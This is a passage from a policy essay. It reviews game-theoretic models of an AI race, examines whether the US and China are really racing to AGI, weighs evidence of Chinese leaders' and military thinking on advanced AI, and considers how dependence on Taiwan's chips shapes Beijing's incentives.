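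If everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing the race. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% chance of disaster, while one that is 0.9 ahead accepts 10%. The risk is therefore greatest in close races between enemies. In this model, less enmity always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too.

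Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, looked for the point at which racing stops being the dominant choice. Two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them builds AGI and gets a benefit A, and the other gets B from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. (This c has nothing to do with the cost of war in the earlier model.) Racing dominates when

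(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of winning that a country gains by accelerating alone, multiplied by the difference between the values of winning and losing. It equals 24 when A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. A shared harm of 20 is too small to stop the race, although both countries would be 20 better off if neither accelerated. If the shared harm exceeds 24, the game becomes an assurance game.

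Mutual acceleration remains stable in this model however large the cost c becomes, because one accelerating country is enough to bring on the whole cost and its rival saves nothing by holding back. That assumption rules out a game of chicken. It is debatable, since two rushed programmes could well be more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues list relaxing it among the changes that could alter their results.

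The paper also models a game with many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. With the same numbers as before but c at 10, accelerating alone has a net advantage of 14 once AGI arrives. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as its ordinary returns are about 1.6 a round higher than those from accelerating alone. If the chance is one in two, they have to be 14 higher. So restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is when it would matter most. The threat of retaliation can help, but only if each country can detect that the other has sped up.

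Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a more pessimistic result. Its simplest game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries choose to sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs or the option of a preemptive strike.

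*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) covers a later stage, when the race is under way and each country only has to decide when to deploy its AGI. A misaligned AGI would hurt both countries equally, whoever built it. So when a country compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first, the harm from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, and its size doesn't affect the decision.

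Suppose that AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, costs 10 to deploy and leaves nothing for whoever comes second, and that a failure would do 1,000 in damage to each country. If the other country will deploy anyway, both face the risk of damage regardless, so going first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But the expected damage is 200, so deploying is better than neither country deploying only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the damage doubles, the region stretches from 12.5 to 512.5. Nuclear deterrence works the other way, because a country that doesn't attack avoids the war, and more destructive weapons give it more reason not to attack.

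Tan's result assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy anyway, with the same risk. If both might wait and use the time for safety research, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan does not claim otherwise, since Tan describes countries that are already racing, while the RAND report describes countries deciding whether to race.

The result gets worse if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. A country that gives itself an 80% chance of building AGI safely, and its rival 70%, has an extra reason to go first, worth a tenth of the damage from a catastrophe, or 100 in the example. It therefore hurries more the worse it expects a catastrophe to be. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

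The most hopeful of these papers is by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, who ask when self-interest alone would lead a country to pause work on superintelligence. In their model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts, and one that pauses first and then wins has none. They measure the cost of losing control against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest that small advantages largely decide, their formulas give the following:

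| Cost of losing control | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

If the technology is less predictable, cutting corners gives less of an advantage and pausing becomes easier. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Anyone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would put the harm far above any of these numbers.

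Countries behave differently when one is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both chose the same policy. For costs between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses even if the laggard races. The laggard does race, because the leader's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. With the United States ahead, China would be the one tempted to race.

Roussel and colleagues reach a different conclusion from RAND and Tan largely because they think a careful country can still do some good while its rival races, since it might win and give the world a safe AI. But their "pause" sounds more like careful development than a moratorium, because if both countries pause, each keeps the same chance of winning as if both had raced. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. To support the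 claim that fear of losing control is growing, the paper cites open letters, American polls and new government safety institutes, which are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders fear.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps thinks a long wait for AGI is more dangerous than haste, although most of this work treats haste as the danger. During a long wait, everyone expects AGI but nobody knows how close anyone else is, so states misjudge each other and make mistakes. Kreps's main example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI arrived sooner, and governments could follow progress through test results and the size of training runs, they would spend less time guessing.

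Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists. Leaders could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. If both sides' systems made similar forecasts, fewer moves would come as a surprise. Kreps concedes that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may be at a disadvantage.

Brundage replies that competition is already making companies careless. In 2023, labs sometimes held a finished model back for many months. By 2025, outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. The labs also expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years, but were years away from being able to keep out well-resourced foreign spies. Brundage thinks national security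 agencies will face the same pressure as they adopt AI.

Brundage points out that the Cold War superpowers reached a fairly stable balance only after years of developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction, talking to each other's militaries and setting up crisis communications. A fast race would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also leave both sides less time for these steps.

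The Armstrong model complicates the case for openness. When two teams are at full enmity, and capability and safety count equally, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. It rises to 67% if everyone's capabilities are public, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts corners on safety. At half the enmity, the figures are zero and 42%. But these results concern only information about who is ahead, whereas a government in an assurance game needs to know whether its rival is holding back.

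On balance, Brundage has the stronger argument. Kreps's proposal needs both speed and openness, and rivals in a hurry have more to hide. Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would let governments speed up considerably and still have years to adjust. They would have far less time if an intelligence explosion is already in its early stages, as Rendall and colleagues think it arguably is. Kreps is still right that secrecy is dangerous, and even a slow race would be unsafe if rivals could not see each other's work.

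### Is it really a race?

All the games so far assume that the players know they are in a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing only if its main aim in decisions about frontier AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race had begun by that standard, although many people in Washington talk as if it had.

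Transformer traces the story of an AI race with China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the company would need billions of dollars in public funding to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors also cited competition with China when they asked for a larger military AI budget, and in 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing claimed that it would let China take the lead.

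Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI. President Trump has since said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Companies profit from this claim, but it could still be true, and some of the people making it are sincere. The stronger objection is that it doesn't fit the evidence from China. Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise its computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would require, and that Chinese labs invest a fraction of what Western labs do. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

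Critics, including Transformer and The Cairo Review, also worry that talk of an AI race is, or could become, a self-fulfilling prophecy. In July 2025, Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

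Whether talk can have this effect depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides race whatever they believe about each other, so race talk does little additional harm. In the assurance game, it could determine whether China races. With the payoffs above, the Chinese government holds back if it is 85% sure that the United States will, but races if it is only 75% sure. If American race talk lowered its confidence that far, China would race, and Washington would conclude that it had been right to expect this.

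NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, takes the opposite view. It argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and hardware, so its best strategy is to slow everyone else down while it speeds up. NIPP expects the Communist Party to make sure that nobody in China obeys any rules on AI, and compares this with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating on nuclear arms control. If that is right, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and American restraint would be wasted. But a country that is behind would try to catch up whether it wanted AGI first or just a strong industry, so Chinese investment in chips and models does not show which of these China wants.

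*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves open whether the rivalry is a real arms race or ordinary modernisation. Both countries compete hard over chips and models, but at present the push to reach AGI first seems to come mostly from American companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race. They don't think China is certain to, and they add that U.S. actions will affect China's choice. American labs are also racing each other. Brundage attributes the corner-cutting seen so far to competition between companies, which would continue even if China dropped out.

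## What China's leaders and strategists believe about advanced AI

The claim's first premise is that Beijing comes to expect a decisive American lead. The Politburo, the about two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party, deliberates in secret and publishes only short summaries, so outsiders have to use other evidence to infer what Xi and his colleagues think about AGI.

Speeches show what leaders want people to hear. Five-year plans are more informative, because ministries and provinces have to carry them out, but they list goals and seldom mention fears. Spending is hard to fake but can mislead, since a government that badly wanted AGI would still spend less than the Americans if it couldn't get enough chips. Procurement notices show what the army is trying to buy, apart from anything it buys in secret. Scholars write more freely than officials, and some advise officials, but it is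 rarely clear which ones have any influence.

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also ambiguous, because it can mean "general-purpose AI". The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed this out in 2025, according to the introduction to *PLA Daily translation*, a LessWrong post. An official who praises it might mean a machine that can do nearly any job, or just a chatbot that can translate and write code.

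### Official policy

In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, one of its half-day meetings on subjects that Xi chooses. *China's AI Strategy*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, quotes the state broadcaster's headline, which called for "self-reliance and self-strengthening" and an "application-oriented approach". AEI concludes that China is racing to embed AI throughout its economy, not to reach AGI first.

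Four months later the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for this in its "AI Plus" programme, which aims for 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The name stands for AI plus manufacturing, AI plus scientific research and so on, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explained in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026).

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes AI Plus among its priorities. It mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and has a full chapter on computing power, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) adds that the plan lists AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy. Sheehan calls AI "far and away the technology they care the most about".

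China's leaders clearly consider AI important. It is harder to tell what kind of AI they have in mind, because a country that wanted AI in nearly all of its factories, offices and hospitals would need a great deal of computing power even if its government were not pursuing AGI.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and asked how people could "get along with thinking machines" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). His question suggests that he expects AI to do more than improve factories. His comparison puts AI among technologies that took decades to spread and benefited whoever used them well.

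The comparison with steam is not entirely comforting for a Chinese leader. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, British steamships helped defeat a China that had not industrialised, and the party teaches that war as the start of a century of humiliation. Remler traces the party's belief that technology decides great-power competition back to at least 1978, and quotes Xi calling technology "the main arena of international competition". Leaders who think this way have good reason to fear falling behind. But if they expect AI to work like steam, they also expect to have decades to catch up, and a slow shift in power gives a declining state little reason to attack.

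VandeHei writes that both governments are certain the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades, economically and militarily. This is an American journalist's summary of Chinese thinking, and it describes a contest lasting decades, whereas an intelligence explosion might last months.

Chinese officials are much more open about their political fears. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs China's main intelligence agency, warned publicly that others could use AI for "cognitive warfare against China" and so threaten its political and ideological security. VandeHei concludes that the leadership worries less about rogue AI ending humanity than about AI turning against the regime. Remler cites Chinese military commentators who were already arguing in 2023 that Western AI systems learn Western political values from their training data and could subtly influence their users.

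Fear of this kind could matter for the claim, because a government may run enormous risks to avoid being overthrown, even if it never expects to lose a war. But Beijing has less risky defences against a subversive chatbot than attacking the United States. It censors, requires Chinese models to "reflect socialist core values" and promotes them at home and abroad.

### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

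*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) is one of the most recent attempts to judge whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. He considers four interpretations of China's approach and thinks it may be best understood as a messy, still-developing mix of all four.

Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. AGI is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet", and he thinks it might never be.

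The Jamestown Foundation, another American think tank, sees a much firmer commitment and argues that AGI is now part of how China plans to modernise (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). On its account, a 2018 Politburo session defined frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power, Beijing and several provinces set up AGI initiatives from 2020, and AI Plus tied AGI-related targets to national development goals. Jamestown thinks the party wants both breakthroughs and adoption and expects each to help the other, so it rejects the usual contrast between the two.

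Part of this disagreement stems from translation. Kyle Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, looked at a Beijing city policy document on promoting *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase often translated as "AGI". The document covers computing infrastructure, data, models and applications, as ordinary AI policies do, and doesn't mention a radical transformation of society. Chan found the phrase almost interchangeable with the Chinese term for AI. If that holds for other local policies, most Chinese "AGI" initiatives are ordinary AI initiatives.

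Jamestown is more convincing when it says that adoption and breakthroughs can go together. A government can put AI into ports and mines while its labs work on something more ambitious, and profits from adoption can help pay for the research. The adoption targets therefore show what Beijing wants most urgently but don't rule out an interest in AGI.

China's lower spending on AI also suggests that Beijing doesn't expect the first AGI to settle the rivalry. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026, and writes that Chinese companies are "playing a different game". Chinese labs invest far less, but that is partly because export controls leave them fewer good chips to buy. Beijing's failure to pool the country's scarce chips, which Transformer pointed out, is better evidence.

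All of this is about whether China wants AGI, but the claim depends on China fearing an American one. A country can do one without the other. Most countries that fear a neighbour's nuclear weapons have no nuclear programme of their own, and a government could build AGI purely for economic growth without believing that a rival's AGI would defeat it.

There is less evidence about whether China's leaders are afraid, but it suggests they are calm. Sheehan says that Americans interpret every new result in terms of how close AGI is, while China's political leaders haven't been drawn to the conclusion that it is close and judge each piece of evidence without assuming so. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would have to find valuable tasks for it and do them more cheaply than by other means. China's AI Plus policy seems to be based on the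 same idea. If applying a technology matters more than inventing it, a country that gets AGI a year late but has prepared its whole economy to use it could still come out ahead.

### Founders who want AGI and a professor who doubts it

Chinese AI companies are more ambitious than their government. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Moonshot also says it aims to build AGI. Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human intervention.

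Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most observers believe, but admits to being an outlier. Chorzempa says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, letting American labs work on the hard problems of alignment and security and expecting to build on the results. A company with that strategy has little reason to want American labs sabotaged, at least until it thinks it could get ahead of them.

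Founders don't make policy, but they have access to the people who do. Xi met Liang in 2025. Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse a party request, so the state could also redirect the labs quickly if it changed its mind. The founders' ambitions matter mainly because, if Xi ever decided that AGI was urgent, China would already have companies trying to build it and people able to explain it to him.

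Many Chinese researchers also expect AGI to arrive by a different route. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese support for "embodied" AI, both as a business and as a path to AGI. The term means AI in robots, drones and other machines that act in the physical world. According to American Affairs, Chinese advocates of embodied AI tend to doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and expect more from systems that improve by interacting with the world. It adds that the most influential view in China is still that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity.

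Reaching AGI through robots would be slower than reaching it through software. A coding agent can run thousands of experiments overnight, while robots have to be built first and then handle physical objects in real time. People who expect AGI to come through robots therefore have little reason to expect a rival to gain a large lead within months.

They may hold this view partly because it suits them. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose essay Thompson quotes, observes that China has a strong robotics industry but too few chips, while the United States has plenty of chips but weaker manufacturing. Qian argues that if each country imagines a future built on what it already has, neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building. Beijing could then miss an American intelligence explosion until it was well under way. China's leaders would be calm now but perhaps suddenly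 alarmed later, and in the toy model that alarm could turn a leader who would wait into one who attacks.

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. Di is worth reading because he often meets officials from several ministries, including the industry ministry and the state planning commission. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he compares American AI labs to Daoists seeking immortality, because the labs hope that a language model will one day suddenly become enlightened and godlike. China, he writes, treats AI as a skilled craftsman who gets a little better at each job.

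Di understands the argument for a decisive strategic advantage but doesn't believe it. In his account, Americans expect a superintelligence to speed up its own evolution and then crush everyone else in a "dimension reduction strike", Liu Cixin's science-fiction term for an advanced civilisation destroying a more primitive one. Di writes that AI may keep getting closer to superintelligence without ever reaching it, and that the American boom resembles the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. He expects the boom to reach hysteria and burst before the end of 2030. In the meantime, he argues, China should win over developing countries with cheap, open models, much as Mao's forces built strength in the countryside before taking the cities.

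If Xi shares this view, the claim's first premise is false. A leader who thinks a rival is wasting money on something unachievable should let it continue, because cutting off its chips would help the rival by stopping the waste.

Parts of Di's case are now out of date. He cited firms that had found AI-written code less efficient than their programmers' work, but by 2026 coding agents were doing a crucial share of the engineering in AI development, according to Rendall and colleagues. Di also expects AI to be at least as disruptive as the Industrial Revolution and to destroy jobs without creating many new ones, so he is not a sceptic about AI in general. In an introduction to the essay, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, suggests that Xi's own faith in AI as a cure for the country's problems is "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence.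 If she is right, Xi values AI for what it can do for China, and his high hopes for it may make him easier to convince that a rival's version is dangerous.

### What the army writes and buys

Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI, but acknowledged having no view into the country's defence sector, which is the most likely place for a secret programme if China has one. Researchers have learned a little about that sector by reading what the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) and people connected to it publish.

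Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reviewed 130 Chinese-language journal articles published from 2020 to 2022 on AI and future warfare. He closely examined the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry wrote 16 and civilian academics wrote 12. Most of the others gave no affiliation. Over three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the army, the defence industry or other state bodies.

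In the wider literature, Chinese defence experts are enthusiastic about AI and think it gives China a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States militarily. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly at the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called the shift to AI-enabled warfare a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

But many authors feared that the PLA was still behind. They worried about the quality of its data and sensors, whether its networks would keep working in a major war, and how well it tests new systems. Many also didn't trust the AI itself, writing that unreliable systems could kill civilians, fire on Chinese troops, or start or escalate a war.

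These writers believe that AI can change the military balance, which partly supports the first premise. They mostly have in mind AI that finds targets, guides drones and helps commanders decide faster. A rival can copy or counter each of these advantages, and none would leave the loser unable to resist.

Because Bresnick chose the 59 articles for discussing obstacles, they can't show how common such worries are among Chinese officers. But 45 percent of the articles in the full sample did discuss obstacles, which is a lot for a political system in which criticising the army can harm a career. Bresnick doesn't claim that the authors have any influence, and notes that censorship may have removed some articles. A bigger limitation is that the sample ends a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the study can't show what Chinese officers now think about large language models, let alone superintelligence.

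The army's own newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, has since published an article, translated in the LessWrong post, on the kind of warfare AGI might bring. The army evidently lets people discuss the idea, though a newspaper article is not military doctrine.

Procurement offers newer evidence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals, which invite suppliers to bid, from January 2023 to December 2024. The PLA sought AI for every domain of war, including tools to sharpen its sensors, combine data from many sources and support decisions. Some decision tools were for choosing targets, while others would use publicly available data to advise on strategy. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises an article in which the same researchers described drone swarms,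 deepfake tools, ship tracking and systems for finding targets in space.

A request shows that somebody in the army wants something, but a supplier may not be able to deliver it. Contract awards are a better guide to what the army buys, and CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) refers to a separate study of 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years.

The PLA seems to be buying AI mostly to fight the kind of war it already plans for, only faster. Its procurement records are good evidence of these everyday ambitions, but they reveal little about its leaders' views on AGI. An army that expected superintelligence to make its forces obsolete within a few years might spend differently, but armies buy for the near future regardless of what they fear in the long run, and a secret AGI project would not appear in public tenders.

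### What could change Beijing's mind

Since Xi's speech in July 2026, Beijing has had new evidence to consider about American AI progress. In November 2026 METR, an independent AI evaluator, published an assessment based on access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. An intelligence explosion would begin this way, but faster progress on well-specified tasks could also level off.

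The same month, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Chinese analysts could dismiss this news or take it seriously. Anthropic made its statement in a filing for its stock market listing, and anyone who shares Di's view of the American AI boom will take it for another story told to investors. METR's estimate is harder to dismiss, because METR has no shares to sell. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. A suspicious government might wonder what the redacted evidence shows, and it can't know whether the truth is better or worse than it imagines.

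Chinese officials would probably give more weight to evidence from Chinese labs, since they would not need to trust an American company or evaluator. If DeepSeek or Moonshot found that its own models were doubling the pace of its research, officials could also estimate what the same methods might achieve with ten times as many chips. Judging by public models, Chinese labs are only a few months behind American ones, so they may see a similar speedup soon if the American one is real.

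American officials could also persuade Beijing that AGI is decisive by saying that it is. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued, in Sheehan's paraphrase, that everything would be over if the United States lost AI to China, because a superintelligent China could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this, and says that nuclear specialists also find it hard to believe. But even if Bessent is wrong, Chinese officials can infer from his argument that a senior member of the American government thinks superintelligence could let the United States do the same to China.

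Some Chinese scholars already see American policy as a bid for supremacy. Lu Chuanying, writing for China-US Focus, argues that orders and plans from Trump's first term reinforced an existing U.S. strategy of technological leadership in AGI. One of them, the 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, covered AI in general, so by "AGI" Lu may only mean general-purpose AI. Confusion over the term can therefore make each country's aims look more extreme to the other.

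Stokes's report provided the clearest recent test of Chinese reactions. Besides its analysis of China, the report discussed sabotage and even military strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI first, according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). Chinese media reported on this within days.

Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, told Kankan News (2026), a Shanghai news service, that Americans had begun to treat AGI like a nuclear weapon that they must contain. Peng thinks the comparison is wrong because AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, will be the foundation for almost all future technology, as the internet is now, and nobody calls the internet a weapon. He took the proposal as a sign that the United States was getting impatient.

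The nationalist news site Guancha (2026) called the idea "extremely reckless" in its headline. The phrase echoes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned that such a strike would risk a war between two nuclear powers. A longer version of what appears to be the same article, on Huaqiao (2026), a site for overseas Chinese readers, concedes that a think tank's report is not American policy and adds that technological competition is no reason to declare war.

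These commentators don't speak for the government, but their argument fits official policy. A country that regards AI as the new electricity will naturally be outraged by talk of bombing data centres. It would also be awkward for Beijing to maintain that data centres are civilian infrastructure and then attack American ones, though the contradiction might not stop it. The coverage may also have had an unintended effect on Chinese readers, many of whom had heard that AGI was a Silicon Valley fantasy. They learned from it that people in Washington consider AGI worth risking a war.

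## How dependence on Taiwan's chips changes Beijing's incentives

American AI companies get nearly all of their best chips from Taiwan, and American export controls keep most of those chips out of China. Some analysts conclude that Beijing now has less to lose and more to gain from a halt in Taiwan's production than it used to. Their view reverses the older idea that the chip factories keep Taiwan safe.

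### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison described a "silicon shield" in 2000. According to a 2026 essay on the news site Domino Theory, he thought the United States, Japan and Europe would not let China cut off Taiwan's exports of computer hardware. A later version of the argument adds that China needs the chips too. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, notes that Taiwan's leaders sometimes combine the two points.

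Taiwan's chip industry protects it in two ways, and either protection could fail while the other holds. The United States would have less reason to fight for Taiwan if it made its own leading-edge chips, and China would have less reason to leave the factories alone if it couldn't buy their best chips anyway.

Some Taiwanese officials now play down the silicon shield. Chen Ming-chi, the deputy foreign minister, told Foreign Policy, "I'm not a true believer in the silicon shield", and said that Taiwan's geography, values and democracy mattered before its semiconductors did. President Lai Ching-te has argued that American support for Taiwan is older than the shield. This argument is convenient for the government because Taiwan's most important company is building factories in Arizona. Most Taiwanese think the move abroad weakens the shield, according to Domino Theory.

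Defense Priorities also thinks the shield is weak, for a different reason. If Beijing believed it was about to lose Taiwan for good, it might accept enormous economic losses to prevent that.

The think tank is just as sceptical of the opposite fear, common in 2021 and 2022, that China would invade to capture the chip factories. The factories would be a "hollow prize", because they need machines and materials that only the United States and its allies supply, and many of the engineers might not stay. In 2022 the Chinese economist Chen Wenling did call for China to seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. But China could not run the factories for long, so any serious argument that chips give it a reason to attack has to be that an attack would deny them to America.

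### Ben Thompson's argument

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived in Taipei on and off for two decades, made that argument in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, February 2025).

He first gives two reasons China has had for delaying a war over Taiwan. Its military position relative to Taiwan and the United States was improving every year, so it would fare better in a later war. It also needed TSMC's chips, and a war would probably destroy the factories.

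American restrictions then weakened the second reason. In 2020, when the first Trump administration barred Huawei from using TSMC, Ben Thompson warned that cutting China off would reduce TSMC's value as a deterrent. By 2025 Huawei was getting its AI chips from SMIC instead, and DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese lab could build excellent models with limited hardware. China still wanted TSMC's best chips, but it was learning to manage without them.

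American dependence on Taiwan's chips grew over the same years. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and the ones that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, so a halt in production there would now damage American AI more than Chinese AI.

Advanced AI also weakens the first reason to wait. If the United States is about to develop militarily important AI and China can't get the chips to match it, waiting no longer improves China's position. Ben Thompson concludes that it would then be prudent for Beijing to move sooner, particularly while the American effort relies on factories that China can reach.

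He repeated the argument in January 2026 in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, adding that Chinese missiles could destroy the factories without an invasion. He wrote that if the United States alone had AI that made it militarily unassailable, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board".

The 2025 version is stronger. By the time America has AI that makes it unassailable, the chips running that AI will already be in American data centres, and destroying a factory in Taiwan would not stop them working. China would therefore have to act earlier, while America still needed many more chips than it had.

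Ben Thompson proposes making China depend on TSMC again. He would let Chinese companies, including Huawei, have their chips made there and buy Nvidia's best products. He would also close the loopholes in the controls on chipmaking machines, so that SMIC could not become a substitute. In the meantime, the United States would subsidise its own factories, both for leading-edge chips at Intel and for the older, cheaper chips used in cars and refrigerators. Many of those older chips also come from Taiwan. He admits that parts of the plan strike him as distasteful or even dangerous.

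### A window that closes

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick reach a similar conclusion by focusing more on how long American dependence will last. As TSMC's factories in the United States become self-sufficient, cutting off Taiwan will do less damage to American AI. If Beijing wants to exploit this vulnerability, it has an incentive to do so while it lasts.

They point out that several political dates fall in the same few years. Xi has ordered the Chinese army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. The Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, possibly Xi's last as leader, and both the United States and Taiwan elect presidents in 2028. But they list reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and corruption scandals that cast doubt on the army's readiness.

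Domino Theory argues that American chip factories might make a halt in Taiwan's production tolerable for the United States. Beijing might then doubt that Washington would fight over the island. So American self-sufficiency would weaken one reason for China to attack, but also one reason for the United States to defend Taiwan. Which effect is larger depends on how much chips already mattered to each government.

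Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect meaningful independence from Taiwan's chips before 2030, and the news since then mostly supports them. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, and on 4 December 2026 it broke ground on a fifth factory there. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that only the first factory is producing chips so far. TSMC aims to make 3-nanometre chips in volume at the second from the second half of 2027, and more advanced chips at the third by the end of the decade.

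The Taiwanese news outlet SETN (2026) reported figures that the industry analyst Handel Jones gave to The New York Times. TSMC's Arizona factory processes about 30,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, while TSMC makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan. Arizona is about two generations behind the best factories in Taiwan, and will probably still be two behind when the second factory opens. Taiwan's rules require TSMC's foreign factories to stay at least one generation behind.

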